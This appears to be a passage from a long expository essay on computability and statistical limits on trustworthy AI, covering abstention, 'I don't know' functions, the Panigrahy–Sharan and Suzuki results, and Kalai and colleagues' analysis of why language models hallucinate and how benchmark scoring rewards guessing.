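The plain-language version of part V has the system always abstain at the tie, but many other designs are possible. A system with budget *n* could also search the first *n* ZFC proofs for one showing that the two rates are equal, and reply (1, 1) if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, this never leads to an error, because any real difference between the rates would show up in a finite calculation that ZFC can reproduce. This system answers many wordings of the tie, including the one in which both programs simply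 return 0.5.

No such improvement covers every wording. If a trustworthy system answered each wording at some budget, we could try the budgets in turn and get an acceptable answer to any wording, which would again contradict part II. But we can always improve a trustworthy system by storing the answer to a wording it misses, so there is no best trustworthy system for the dosage problem.

### A fixed cut-off

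In practice, someone can fix the budget at 13. The system is then trustworthy and has no giving-up parameter. It always halts after at most 13 comparisons and is never wrong. Its "I don't know" function is decidable, because we can run the system and see whether it abstains.

The drawback is that the system abstains on some near ties that a larger budget would have settled. For example, it abstains if one description always returns 0.5 and the other returns 0.5 up to *n* = 20 and 0.5 + 2⁻²⁰ after that, although a budget of 22 would be enough to identify the faster treatment. The same thing happens at a smaller gap for any other fixed budget.

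How much this matters depends on which patients arrive. Suppose the higher rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.51. A system with a cut-off of 13 abstains on fewer than one patient in twenty, and one with a cut-off of 23 on fewer than one in 20,000. Raising the cut-off by one halves the bound. For patients like these, the infinitely many wordings that the system can't answer matter little in practice. Someone who chose the wordings to cause trouble could make it abstain every time, but could never make it answer wrongly.

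Bastounis and colleagues conclude that every trustworthy AI must compute an "I don't know" function, at least implicitly. This is true, but it is a weak requirement, because a program that always abstains also computes such a function, one that is 0 everywhere. The function matters because it describes what a system can answer, and two equally trustworthy systems may differ enormously in what they can answer.

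They also suggest making a chatbot trustworthy one kind of question at a time. If the prompt identifies a question as a dosage problem, the chatbot passes it to the program from part V, and similar programs could handle other kinds of question. The chatbot would be trustworthy only on the kinds of question these programs handle.

### Yes-or-no questions that have a proof

The same trade-off appears in yes-or-no questions. Imamura derives it from two listable sets, *A* and *B*, that are *computably inseparable*, meaning that they are disjoint and no algorithm that always halts can reply "first" on all of *A* and "second" on all of *B*. Let *S* be a set that contains all of *A* and none of *B*. The questions are whether each number belongs to *S*. The coverage theorem states that no algorithm that always halts with "yes", "no" or "abstain" can both be sound on these questions (never wrong when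 it says "yes" or "no") and cover *A* and *B*.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose there is such an algorithm, *F*. Since it is sound and covers both sets, it replies "yes" on all of *A* and "no" on all of *B*.
2. Replace each "yes" with "first", and each "no" or "abstain" with "second".
3. The new algorithm always halts. It replies "first" on all of *A* and "second" on all of *B*, which contradicts their inseparability.

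As in the argument for part V, replacing the abstentions with a fixed answer turns a system that abstains into one that cannot exist.

Imamura's example from logic is a consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Some sentences are provable in the theory, some are refutable, meaning that their negations are provable, and by Gödel's theorem some are neither. Imamura credits Raymond Smullyan with the classical result that the provable and refutable sentences are computably inseparable. This means that no algorithm that always halts can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain or give any answer on the rest.

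Abstention does not remove this difficulty, even though a search will eventually find a proof or refutation of every sentence that the theory settles. A system that always halts has to stop searching at some point, and it cannot determine whether a proof would have turned up later. A giving-up parameter helps here, as it does in the dosage problem. With budget *n*, the system checks the first *n* proofs and abstains if none of them settles the sentence. It is never wrong, and it answers any given sentence that the theory settles once *n* is large enough for that sentence.

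Even this fails for harder questions. Imamura repeats the theorem for pairs of sets that a program can list but not separate when it can consult an imaginary device that decides the halting problem. No ordinary algorithm can be sound and cover both sets of such a pair, even if it may run forever on other inputs. If one could, a program could use the device to detect when the algorithm would run forever and abstain in those cases, which would separate the sets. A giving-up parameter makes no difference, because trying one budget after another is itself an algorithm that may run forever.

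Imamura doesn't claim a new theorem of computability theory. He presents the result as a clearer statement of what a system loses by abstaining, and doesn't address how often real systems err or whether training and grading discourage them from abstaining. He also writes that the set of guaranteed correct answers may have to be "sharply restricted", which is more than the theorem shows. The theorem shows that a sound system that always halts must leave infinitely many settled sentences unanswered, since a lookup table could supply any finite number of missing answers. But one such system checks every proof of up to a million lines, and it would cover most of what anybody has ever proved in full detail. The theorem also doesn't apply to decidable theories, for which some algorithm answers every settled question correctly. Imamura mentions two of these, Presburger arithmetic and the theory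 of real closed fields, which covers the algebra of the real numbers.

### Accurate, trusted and as good as a person

These gaps might seem tolerable if a system that is never wrong could at least answer whatever people can answer. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, which also appeared at the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, prove that under their definitions it cannot. They consider systems that may reply "don't know", and define three properties:

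- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. This corresponds to Imamura's "sound" and to the "trustworthy" of Bastounis and colleagues.
- It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof or on tests, and it may be mistaken.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every instance of a task for which a person has a provably correct solution.

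Their main theorem states that no system has all three. The first task they consider is to determine whether a program is *well-behaved*, meaning that it halts on every input. In the simplest case the system *A* always halts and uses no randomness. They construct a program *G* that works as follows:

1. Run *A* on the text of *G*.
2. If *A* replies "well-behaved", go into an endless loop.
3. If *A* gives any other reply, stop.

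If *A* replied "well-behaved", *G* would loop, making the reply false. An accurate *A* therefore gives some other reply, so *G* stops and is well-behaved. "Not well-behaved" would then also be false, so *A* must reply "don't know". People who trust *A* can follow this argument to conclude that *G* halts, solving an instance that *A* cannot. *G* works like the program *q* from the halting proof, except that *A* can now avoid the error by giving a third reply.

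This simple case requires hardly any trust. *G* takes no input, so a person or a computer can run it and see that it stops.

The full proof also covers systems that use random numbers or sometimes run forever. Here *G* takes two inputs, a program *P* and a purported record *T* of every step of *A*'s work on *P*. It first checks that the record is valid and ends with the verdict "well-behaved". If so, *G* runs *P* on the pair (*P*, *T*) and returns something different from what *P* returns. Otherwise it stops at once. If *A* is accurate, *P* halts whenever a valid record ends with that verdict, so *G* halts on every input. But *A* can never declare *G* well-behaved. If it did, there would be a record *T* of this, and *G*, run on the pair (*G*, *T*), would have to return something different from what it returns. No finite number of test runs can show that *G* halts on every input, so people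 have to assume that *A* is accurate.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other properties, such as whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful, assuming that *A* always halts and never enters a harmful state itself. They also prove a version for decidable tasks. For any time limit *T*, there is a program that does not halt within *T* steps, and a short proof shows this if *A* is accurate. *A* has to reply "don't know" about this program unless it works for nearly *T* steps itself. The same holds for deciding whether one point in a network of about *T* points can be reached from another, if a program describes the network. An accurate system could still answer these questions by taking the time to check everything.

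### When the system may be unsure

Panigrahy and Sharan also examine a weaker requirement than perfect accuracy. They call a system *calibrated* if, whenever it replies "halts" with some probability *p* above zero, the program's actual probability of halting is within 0.25 of *p*, and likewise for "does not halt". They state that for every calibrated system that always halts, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

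The program runs the system on the program's own text again and again, to estimate whether *p*, the probability of the reply "halts", is above or below one half. If the estimate is above, it loops, and if it is below, it stops. There are four cases:

| Probability *p* that the system replies "halts" | Probability that the program halts | Is the system calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 | No |
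| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1, since the estimate rarely settles | No |
| Between 0 and 0.5 | At least 0.99 | No |
| 0 | At least 0.99 | Possibly |

A calibrated system can therefore never reply "halts" about this program. The further claim that it must always abstain does not quite follow, because under the definition it could reply "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time and still be within 0.25 of the true probability. But that reply would be wrong, and the system still could not give the correct one.

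The definition is also stricter than the usual meaning of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 60 per cent of the days when she forecasts a 60 per cent chance. Panigrahy and Sharan instead apply their condition to each program separately. A program without randomness either halts or doesn't, so a calibrated system may not reply "halts" with a probability of 0.6 for any such program, even if that probability would be right on average over many programs. The theorem therefore does not show that a system calibrated in the forecaster's sense must abstain.

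### Do people face the same limit?

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human minds surpass any machine because people can see the truth of sentences that a given formal system cannot prove. Panigrahy and Sharan note a central objection to this argument: people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. They say their own claim is narrower, since it concerns only systems that are accurate and trusted, and that they are not trying to show that human reasoning is superior in general.

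Their construction would work against a person too. If a program could simulate a particular mathematician, we could write a *G* that simulates her answer to whether *G* is well-behaved and loops if the answer is yes. She could not say yes without being wrong, but a colleague who trusted her could work out that *G* halts. A second AI system that assumes *A* is accurate can solve the original *G* by the same short argument. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that one could train a new version of *A* to solve it, but reply that the new version would then fail on a new *G*. The theorem therefore shows that outsiders who trust a system, whether people or machines, can solve a problem that the system itself cannot.

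The human solution is also only as certain as people's trust in *A*. If they trust *A* because it has passed many tests, their conclusion that *G* halts depends on those tests and is not a mathematical proof. Panigrahy and Sharan's definition still lets people use the accuracy of *A* as a premise. *A* could be given the same premise and reason the same way, but it could not reply "well-behaved", because that reply would make *G* loop.

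## What the proofs assume

To prove that every solver fails somewhere, Bastounis and colleagues put the solver's own code into the question and let the rates depend on its reply. This works only if any program can describe a rate, a question can be long enough to hold the solver's code, the code determines the reply, and a single wrong answer counts as a failure. The solver must also be required to answer with a plan close to the best one. Dropping some of these assumptions removes the impossibility, while dropping others changes little.

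### Numbers given by programs

The polynomial-time algorithm that Leonid Khachiyan published in 1980 can find an exact minimiser of a linear program whose numbers are all given as fractions, even if several minimisers tie. Lasso problems stated in fractions also have exact solutions in fractions. Basis pursuit can have irrational solutions, but an algorithm can find them to within any tolerance because the theory of real closed fields is decidable. For all three kinds of problem in the main theorem, the breakdown tolerance is therefore 0 when the inputs are fractions, and a system that always answers can be right every time.

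Allowing irrational rates would not by itself restore the impossibility. If a question gives each rate as a particular root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, an algorithm can still determine which rate is larger or whether they are equal. The difficulty arises when a description can contain an arbitrary computation, such as a simulation of the solver.

The proofs still hold if only fast descriptions are allowed. When a solver requests a rate to within 2⁻ⁿ, the self-referring descriptions simulate the solver for only *n* steps before replying, so they are already fast.

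A solver that can read a description's text has more information than one that sees only approximations, so impossibility is harder to prove. Earlier mathematicians had shown that the text gives no advantage for real-valued functions with one correct value. Bastounis and colleagues could not rely on that result because their problem has several correct answers at the tie.

### Inputs of any length

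If no question may exceed *L* characters, a finite table of answers is enough in principle, but a much shorter program would also do. It needs only one stored number, *N*, which is how many of the texts of up to *L* characters make the refining algorithm halt. Given a wording of the dosage problem, the program works as follows:

1. Run the refining algorithm on all texts of up to *L* characters side by side.
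2. Stop as soon as *N* of these runs have halted.
3. If the run on the given wording is among them, print its plan. Otherwise, print (1, 1).

Once *N* runs have halted, no others ever will, so every remaining wording describes the tie. *N* has about *L* digits when written in the same alphabet as the questions, so the whole program is only a fixed amount longer than the longest question. No algorithm can find *N* for every *L*, and the program would be too slow to use. Still, limiting the length of questions changes the result, because a program that is always right then exists, although we may have no way to find it.

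Bastounis and colleagues reply that an artificial general intelligence cannot limit the length of the questions it accepts, because it should pass every version of the Turing test. In one version, the interrogator shows a string of zeros followed by a single 1 and asks for its last digit. A person who sees the string in a window with a scrollbar can drag the bar to the end and answer correctly, however long the string is. The interrogator could use a computer to generate longer and longer strings, and a system that accepted at most *M* characters would eventually fail where the person succeeded.

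The argument shows only that such a system needs some way to deal with very long inputs, not that it must give a definite answer to all of them. The person in the example skips nearly the whole string, and a program that opens a file and reads its last character does equally well. If the window contained a million pages of code describing two rates, the person would give up and say so, and a machine that imitated people could do the same.

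### Questions slightly longer than the system

The second reply does not need questions of unlimited length. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a finite universe can hold only finite questions, and calculate how long a hard one has to be. They consider systems written in the programming language MATLAB that always answer. For any such system and any number *K*, they construct *K* questions that it gets wrong, each at most 3,300 + log₁₀ *K* characters longer than the system's own code. The questions differ in the number of treatments, and all treatments after the first two deliver nothing. For a trillion questions, the limit rises by only 12 characters, to 3,312 more than the system's code. The basic 3,300 characters are made up as follows.

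| Part of the question | What it does | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| English text | Asks for a plan within 0.1 of a best one | 879 |
| One line of code | Names the program that gives the rates | 92 |
| gammaApprox | Returns 1/2 for both rates, or slightly less for one of them | 307 |
| phi | Runs the system for a limited time and chooses the rates | 708 |
| gammaFunc | Puts the question to the system and checks its plan | 1,314 |

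The system's own code adds to this. The dose is again 0.2, so the best plan is (0.4, 0) or (0, 0.4). The programs use a clock to carry out the self-referring construction. When someone requests a rate to within 2⁻ⁿ, phi runs a copy of the system on the same question for up to *n* seconds. If the copy finishes after *t* seconds, phi lowers one of the rates by 4⁻ᵗ to make the copy's plan wrong.

The printed code does not quite achieve this, though the mathematical argument is unaffected. Two runs of a program rarely take exactly the same time, so the lowered rate would vary slightly between requests, and a description must always refer to the same number. MATLAB's ordinary arithmetic also rounds 1/2 − 4⁻ᵗ to 1/2 when *t* is above 28, so a system that took longer than 28 seconds would face a tie, where either plan is correct. Counting steps instead of seconds and using exact fractions would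 fix both faults, but would probably make the program somewhat longer.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that if there is enough storage to create a system, there is enough to write down trillions of questions that it gets wrong. So a system that correctly answers all such questions of up to *L* characters must be at least about *L* − 3,300 characters long. For the dosage problem, this bound is nearly the best possible, because the program with the stored number *N* is only a fixed amount longer than *L* and correctly answers every wording of up to *L* characters. No general theorem can therefore guarantee that a system will fail on questions much shorter than itself, although many systems will.

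For a language model, the bound is very large. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, or 14 billion characters at one byte per character. A context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens holds roughly 4 million characters of English, so the guaranteed hard question would be about 3,500 times too long. If the model refuses questions that don't fit, it is abstaining. If it cuts off the excess and answers anyway, the theorem applies, but we would expect mistakes even without the theorem because the model has not seen most of the question.

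The question can contain any program that gives the same replies as the system, so its length does not always depend on the size of the system's file. If a game-playing network learned only by playing against itself, its training program and the random numbers it used are enough to recreate it. If a short rule generates those numbers, the question can be short. Recreating a language model also requires its training text, which is usually larger than the model.

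Bastounis and colleagues point out that the question needs to include only the part of the system's code that handles arithmetic, in particular linear programs, which they expect to be a tiny fraction of the whole. That is plausible for a chatbot that passes every such question unchanged to a separate solver, because the solver alone then determines the answer. But an ordinary neural network has no separate code for arithmetic, because it uses the same parameters to read the question, interpret the code and write the plan.

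One could try to train a small network to stand in for the large one, but the construction then works only if the two agree on the question built from the small network. The simplest stand-in is a program that always prints (0.4, 0). The correct answer to the question built from it is (0, 0.4), and a large model that can interpret a few lines of code may well give that answer. Bastounis and colleagues give no method for finding a stand-in that agrees with a large network on the question that matters, so they have not established that questions guaranteed to be hard for such a network can be short.

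### Every input counts equally

In these proofs, a system fails if it answers even one wording of a question incorrectly, including a wording nobody will send. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) instead ask how likely an error is. They assume that each possible question has some probability of being asked, and define a model's *hallucination probability* as the probability that its answer to a random question is not acceptable. As in Xu and colleagues' definition, nonsense and blank replies count as hallucinations unless they are acceptable answers, but here a question may have several acceptable answers.

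Xu and colleagues choose a computable truth based on which models they want to show make errors. Suzuki and colleagues first strengthen this negative result by describing a single truth on which every possible model makes infinitely many errors. They apply the same diagonal construction to a list of all models. No program can produce this list, and the resulting truth is not computable.

Their positive theorem covers this truth too. It states that one training algorithm can make the hallucination probability as small as anyone likes, whatever the acceptable answers are and however the questions are distributed. The training data must meet three conditions:

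- The training questions come independently from the same distribution as the questions the model will face later.
- Every training answer is acceptable. (Suzuki and colleagues say that it would essentially be enough if the most frequent answer to each question were.)
- There are enough examples. How many depends on the distribution, and one can fix the number in advance only with some guarantee about how rare long questions are.

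The training algorithm in the proof simply memorises. It stores every question with its answer, repeats the stored answer when the question comes up again, and returns a blank reply to anything else. Suppose we want a hallucination probability below ε:

1. Choose a length that questions exceed with a probability of at most ε/2, and ignore all longer questions. Let *k* be the number of possible texts up to that length.
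2. Among these *k* texts, ignore the rarest, as long as their total probability stays below ε/2. Each remaining text then has a probability of at least ε/(2*k*).
3. The probability that *m* random examples miss a particular remaining text is at most (1 − ε/(2*k*))ᵐ, which is no more than *e* to the power −*m*ε/(2*k*).
4. The probability that they miss any of the remaining texts is at most *k* times this. It falls below δ if *m* is greater than (2*k*/ε) · ln(*k*/δ).

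With probability at least 1 − δ, the model has then memorised everything except questions whose total probability is below ε. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space gives about 15 million texts of up to five characters. With ε and δ both at 1 per cent, the formula gives about 63 billion examples for these texts and about 10¹⁴⁸ for texts of up to 100 characters.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that a learner needs data on this scale if we assume nothing about the truth. If there are more than 2*m* equally likely questions with unrelated answers, a learner given *m* examples has seen fewer than half of the questions and has no information about the rest. They show that for any training method, some truth and some distribution lead to an average hallucination probability of at least one half. They do not claim that practical language models need this much data, and they conclude that a theory of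 why such models work has to use the regularities of natural language.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

The positive and negative theorems are consistent because infinitely many questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose question *i* comes up with probability 2⁻ⁱ, so question 1 has probability 1/2 and question 2 has probability 1/4. A model that has memorised the first 20 answers may be wrong on every later question. It would then make infinitely many errors, but those questions together come up less than once in a million times. Memorising ten more answers would reduce that probability about a thousandfold, but the number of errors would still be infinite.

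The same reasoning applies to the dosage problem. For any fixed distribution of wordings, a finite table of answers can make failures as rare as required. But a system that always answers must fail on at least one wording, so if every wording has some chance of being asked, the probability of failure cannot be zero.

If its training answers were right, the memorising model's only errors are blank replies. If it printed "I don't know" instead, it would be trustworthy in Bastounis and colleagues' sense, so the proof gives no reason to prefer a model that always commits to an answer.

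The condition on training answers also hides much of the difficulty. For the halting problem, somebody has to supply the correct verdict on each training program, and no algorithm can do this for all programs. The theorem assumes those verdicts are available. Suzuki and colleagues infer that when hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not computability theory. Their argument requires only that suitable data exist, whether or not anyone could collect them. The inference is reasonable for questions whose answers people already know, but for questions about arbitrary programs, good data may be missing because of uncomputability.

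Suzuki and colleagues defend ignoring rare errors by comparing this to data compression. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem lets an engineer use short codes for the likely messages and ignore the rest, which may be far more numerous but almost never occur. They concede that the acceptable risk depends on the application. An error rate of one in a million means a thousand wrong answers a day for a system that gets a billion questions daily.

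The comparison also requires that nobody chooses questions to cause errors. An attacker who knows a system's code and can send it a long enough question can send the one that makes it fail, even though that question is unlikely to come up in ordinary use.

Bowen Xu objects more broadly that the training questions and the later ones need not come from the same distribution. He agrees that errors can become rare if they do, but argues that a general system has to work in an *open world*, where the future may differ from the past and nobody has fixed the tasks in advance. His examples are Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects to be fed every day until the day it is slaughtered, and a machine exploring an unfamiliar planet. He also thinks such a system should do more than repeat what it has memorised. If it has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and *x* × 2 = *x* + *x*, it should be able to work out 1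 × 2.

This is a serious limit on the positive theorem, which does not cover changed conditions. Xu concludes that errors are inevitable in an open world, but his argument shows only that past experience cannot guarantee their absence. The argument is David Hume's problem of induction. It would apply equally to a machine that could decide the halting problem, so it does not support the computability proofs.

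### Randomness, tools and human help

The code of a system that draws random numbers does not alone determine its answer. In the dosage problem, randomness still cannot raise the probability of a correct answer above one half on every wording. Suppose it could, for some system that always halts and uses fair coin tosses. A program without randomness could then run through every possible sequence of tosses and add up the probabilities of the system's replies. It would print (2, 0) if the system gives the first treatment more time with a probability above one half, (0, 2) if the system gives the second treatment more time with a probability above one half, and (1, 1) otherwise. When the rates differ, the system gives the better treatment more time with a probability above one half, so the program chooses correctly. When the rates are tied, all three plans are correct. The program would therefore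 be right on every wording, which part II rules out.

Tossing a coin to choose between (2, 0) and (0, 2) succeeds with probability at least one half on every wording, so this limit is exact. Bastounis and colleagues prove a more general version, which covers every random source whose probabilities a program can compute. A coin with an uncomputable bias could in theory escape the limit, because the digits of the bias might encode answers to the halting problem. Enough tosses would reveal those answers, but nobody knows how to make or recognise such a coin.

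Tools such as a calculator, a linear programming solver or a proof checker are programs. They can greatly increase the number of questions a system answers correctly, but the system and its tools together are still one algorithm, so the theorem applies to them. The hard question that the theorem guarantees must then contain the tools' code as well as the system's. If the system uses a downloaded copy of the web, the question must contain that too.

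With live web access, the reply may depend on when the question is asked and on what other people have published, so the theorem covers only the system together with a fixed state of the web. Web access can also make hard questions much shorter. If the program in the question can contact the system over the internet, it can request the system's reply instead of containing the system's code. A few thousand characters might then be enough, provided that the system answers both the question and the program's request, gives the same plan each time, and never changes. The rates would no longer come from a self-contained program, but the objection about context windows would not apply.

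Retraining can correct any particular error, but each new version has hard questions of its own.

An AI system and a person working together may fall outside the theorem, depending on whether an algorithm could reproduce everything people do. Bastounis and colleagues derive from the Church–Turing thesis that a Turing machine can simulate any artificial general intelligence. Turing's argument for the thesis concerned people following a fixed procedure, so it does not settle whether the thesis applies to everything a person can do. Human help is useful either way. A nurse who receives two strange programs instead of two rates can call the manufacturer and ask for the figures as decimals, which replaces the question with an easy one. A machine that can refer questions to a person also no longer has to answer everything itself.

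### Answers that may change

The proofs also treat a system's answer as final. If the system may revise its answer, it can start with (1, 1) for the dosage problem and run the refining algorithm in the background. If the rates turn out to differ, it switches to (2, 0) or (0, 2), whichever is correct. It has a definite answer after the first moment, changes it at most once, and eventually has an acceptable answer to every wording. The halting problem has a similar solution, in which the system starts with "runs forever" and switches to "halts" if the program stops.

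However, nobody can always tell whether the revising system's current answer is final. While it shows (1, 1), the rates may be equal, or it may not yet have detected the difference. A user therefore learns no more than from the trustworthy system with a budget, which would output "I don't know" at the same point. The revising system shows a guess instead, and for a near tie that guess has an error of about 1.

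Bastounis and colleagues classify problems by how many such limiting processes they require, a measure called the Solvability Complexity Index. The dosage and halting problems need only one. Deciding whether a program halts on *every* input needs more than one, because no algorithm that keeps revising a single yes-or-no answer will settle on the correct answer for every program.

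## What the theorems say about present language models

The computability proofs show that every model that always answers is wrong on some input. They don't explain why a chatbot gets someone's birthday wrong, because a finite table could hold everyone's birthday. Errors on ordinary questions have statistical causes, and their number depends heavily on how readily a model answers "I don't know".

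### The chatbot demonstrations of 2024

Bastounis and colleagues illustrate their theorem with chatbot conversations. In one set, ChatGPT-4 correctly answered both wordings of the question about Lisa's and John's heights. It also answered correctly when it received numbers as short programs, including two different programs for the number 1.

A second set uses the dosage problem. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced each attempted four tasks, with the same results:

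1. On one dosage problem, the chatbot gave a correct answer.
2. On another, it gave a wrong one.
3. After solving a problem correctly, it could not tell whether a different suggested answer was also correct.
4. It still could not tell when it received a correct answer to compare with the suggestion.

Claude succeeded and failed at the same tasks when they were slightly modified. The last two tasks correspond to part III of the theorem, which states that no algorithm can always tell whether a system's answer is correct, even when given a correct answer. In the dosage problem, knowing that (2, 0) is correct doesn't settle whether (0, 2) is also correct, because both are correct at the tie.

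One conversation of each kind per chatbot is too few to estimate an error rate. The theorem also doesn't explain the failures, because the question it guarantees a large language model will get wrong would be thousands of times too long for the context window. For any single dosage problem, some short program prints a correct plan, so a chatbot that gets the plan wrong has failed at something a computer can do. Bastounis and colleagues cite these conversations when they remark that chatbots often fail on questions people find easy.

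They also show a chatbot failing on their question about a long string of zeros ending in 1, although the question is no harder for a program.

The conversations could not have tested the theorem. Even if a newer model solved all four tasks, it would still fail on infinitely many other wordings, by part II, provided that it always answers. Failure on all four would show only that the model is bad at dosage problems.

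### Why a model invents birthdays

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into a helpful assistant. In *Calibrated language models must hallucinate* (2024), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a lower bound on the errors that remain after pretraining. As Kalai and colleagues summarise it, the hallucination rate for facts that follow no pattern should be at least the share of training facts that appear only once.

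The original setting is narrow. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, the model produces statements without a prompt, and a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. A true statement missing from Wikipedia would therefore count as a hallucination. The setting also doesn't allow the model to answer "I don't know". In 2025, Kalai and colleagues added prompts and abstentions and derived the bound from a more general result. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents a revised version in *Nature* with new experiments.

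The general result compares producing valid statements with recognising them. Suppose there are 100 people, and every statement has the form "this person's birthday is on that date". With 365 possible dates, there are 36,500 statements, of which 100 are valid and 36,400 are errors. The world's text mentions all 100 people equally often and contains no errors, but the model's training data happens to cover only 80 of the people.

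A model that imitates the text well gives each of the 80 known facts a probability of 1 per cent. It spreads the other 20 per cent evenly over the 7,300 statements about the remaining people, because it has no evidence favouring any date. Its statements about these people are wrong 364 times out of 365, so its overall error rate is about 19.9 per cent.

We can also use this model to classify statements, accepting as valid any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/36,400, or one divided by the number of possible errors. The 80 known facts pass easily. Every statement about the other 20 people has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all. On a test in which half the examples are valid statements and half are random errors, it rejects every error but also a fifth of the valid statements. It therefore misclassifies 10 per cent of the examples,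 about half its error rate when it produces statements.

Kalai and colleagues prove that this relationship holds in general:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and errors. The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from the text it imitates. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the text that they make up. In the example |V|/|E| is about 0.003 and δ is 0, so the bound is 19.7 per cent, just below the true figure.

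The factor of two comes from the two ways to misclassify a statement:

- **The classifier accepts an error.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces any error it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much.
- **The classifier rejects a valid statement.** The text contains these rejected statements twice as often as the test does, because only half of the test comes from the text. If δ is small, the model must produce rejected statements about as often as the text contains them. Valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

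A model that repeats only the 80 facts it knows makes no errors. The statements it accepts make up 80 per cent of the text but get all of its probability, so δ is 0.2 and the bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore rules out an error-free model only when the probability it gives to the statements it accepts is close to their share of the text.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the model gives its accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions of the text. Kalai and colleagues show that the possible gain from a small rescaling is proportional to δ, so if training can make such adjustments, it can still improve the model's predictions while δ is large.

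### Facts that appear once

Nobody knows what share of facts the training data is missing, but a method due to Turing can estimate it. The number of examples that appear exactly once in a sample, divided by the size of the sample, estimates the probability that the next example will be new. If a training set contains 100 million questions and answers about birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people who appear only once, then about a fifth of further questions should concern people who do not appear in the training set.

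The model may have memorised the birthdays it saw once. Kalai and colleagues count them only to estimate how many birthdays it has never seen. They exclude "I don't know" answers from the count because a model that copies the text learns to give that answer about as often as it appears there. Adding abstentions to the training data therefore doesn't eliminate errors as long as the text still contains dates that the model has had no chance to learn.

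The exact bound is the share of facts seen once minus three corrections: two divided by the number of wrong answers per question, a term for sampling error that shrinks as the training set grows, and δ. For 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates, the first two total about 2 percentage points, so with δ near zero the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18 per cent. With only a thousand examples, the sampling term would exceed 100 per cent and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm comes close to the bound while keeping δ at zero, so the bound can't be raised much.

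The bound sets no minimum error rate for facts that appear often in the training data. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, and Kalai and colleagues expect this because every capital appears many times in the data. They concede that references to books and articles fit this pattern less well. Most publications are mentioned in several places, yet models have often invented references. These errors are consistent with the bound, which is only a minimum, but the bound doesn't explain them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

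Some models err because of how they represent text. Kalai and colleagues take the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", which should continue with "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two, makes the same prediction for both because both end in "out of". If the two prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts at counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has one. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to language models processing text in chunks called tokens rather than in letters.

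None of these arguments uses computability. Kalai and colleagues assume a finite set of plausible statements, so there is always a program that stores the right answers. A machine that could decide the halting problem would do no better on a birthday it had never seen, because it would still lack the data. A model that knew every birthday would still fail on some self-referring wording of the dosage problem if it had to answer.

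### Why later training leaves errors in place

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked about people who don't appear in its training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

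"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench's grading instructions seem to rank a fair answer with factual errors above one that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" may score lower than a hallucination.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues added a simple safeguard to four models to see what accuracy scores reward. Each model answered the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark twice, then judged whether its two answers to each question agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The table shows percentages without and with the safeguard. The researchers published the percentage of correct answers and that percentage minus the percentage of wrong answers. The other columns are calculated from these figures and are accurate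 to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 |

The safeguard removed far more wrong answers than right ones from every model, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out. The safeguard also differs from a cut-off in the dosage problem, where the system gives up some answers but is never wrong. Agreement between two answers doesn't prove that they are correct, so the models still made errors after abstaining on 30 to 49 per cent of the questions.

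When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in each question, as they recommend, the safeguard improved the average score of all four models at every penalty they tried, including no penalty. With no penalty, abstaining was pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers. But when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than abstaining on every question. Telling a model the penalty therefore doesn't by itself make it judge its own knowledge well.

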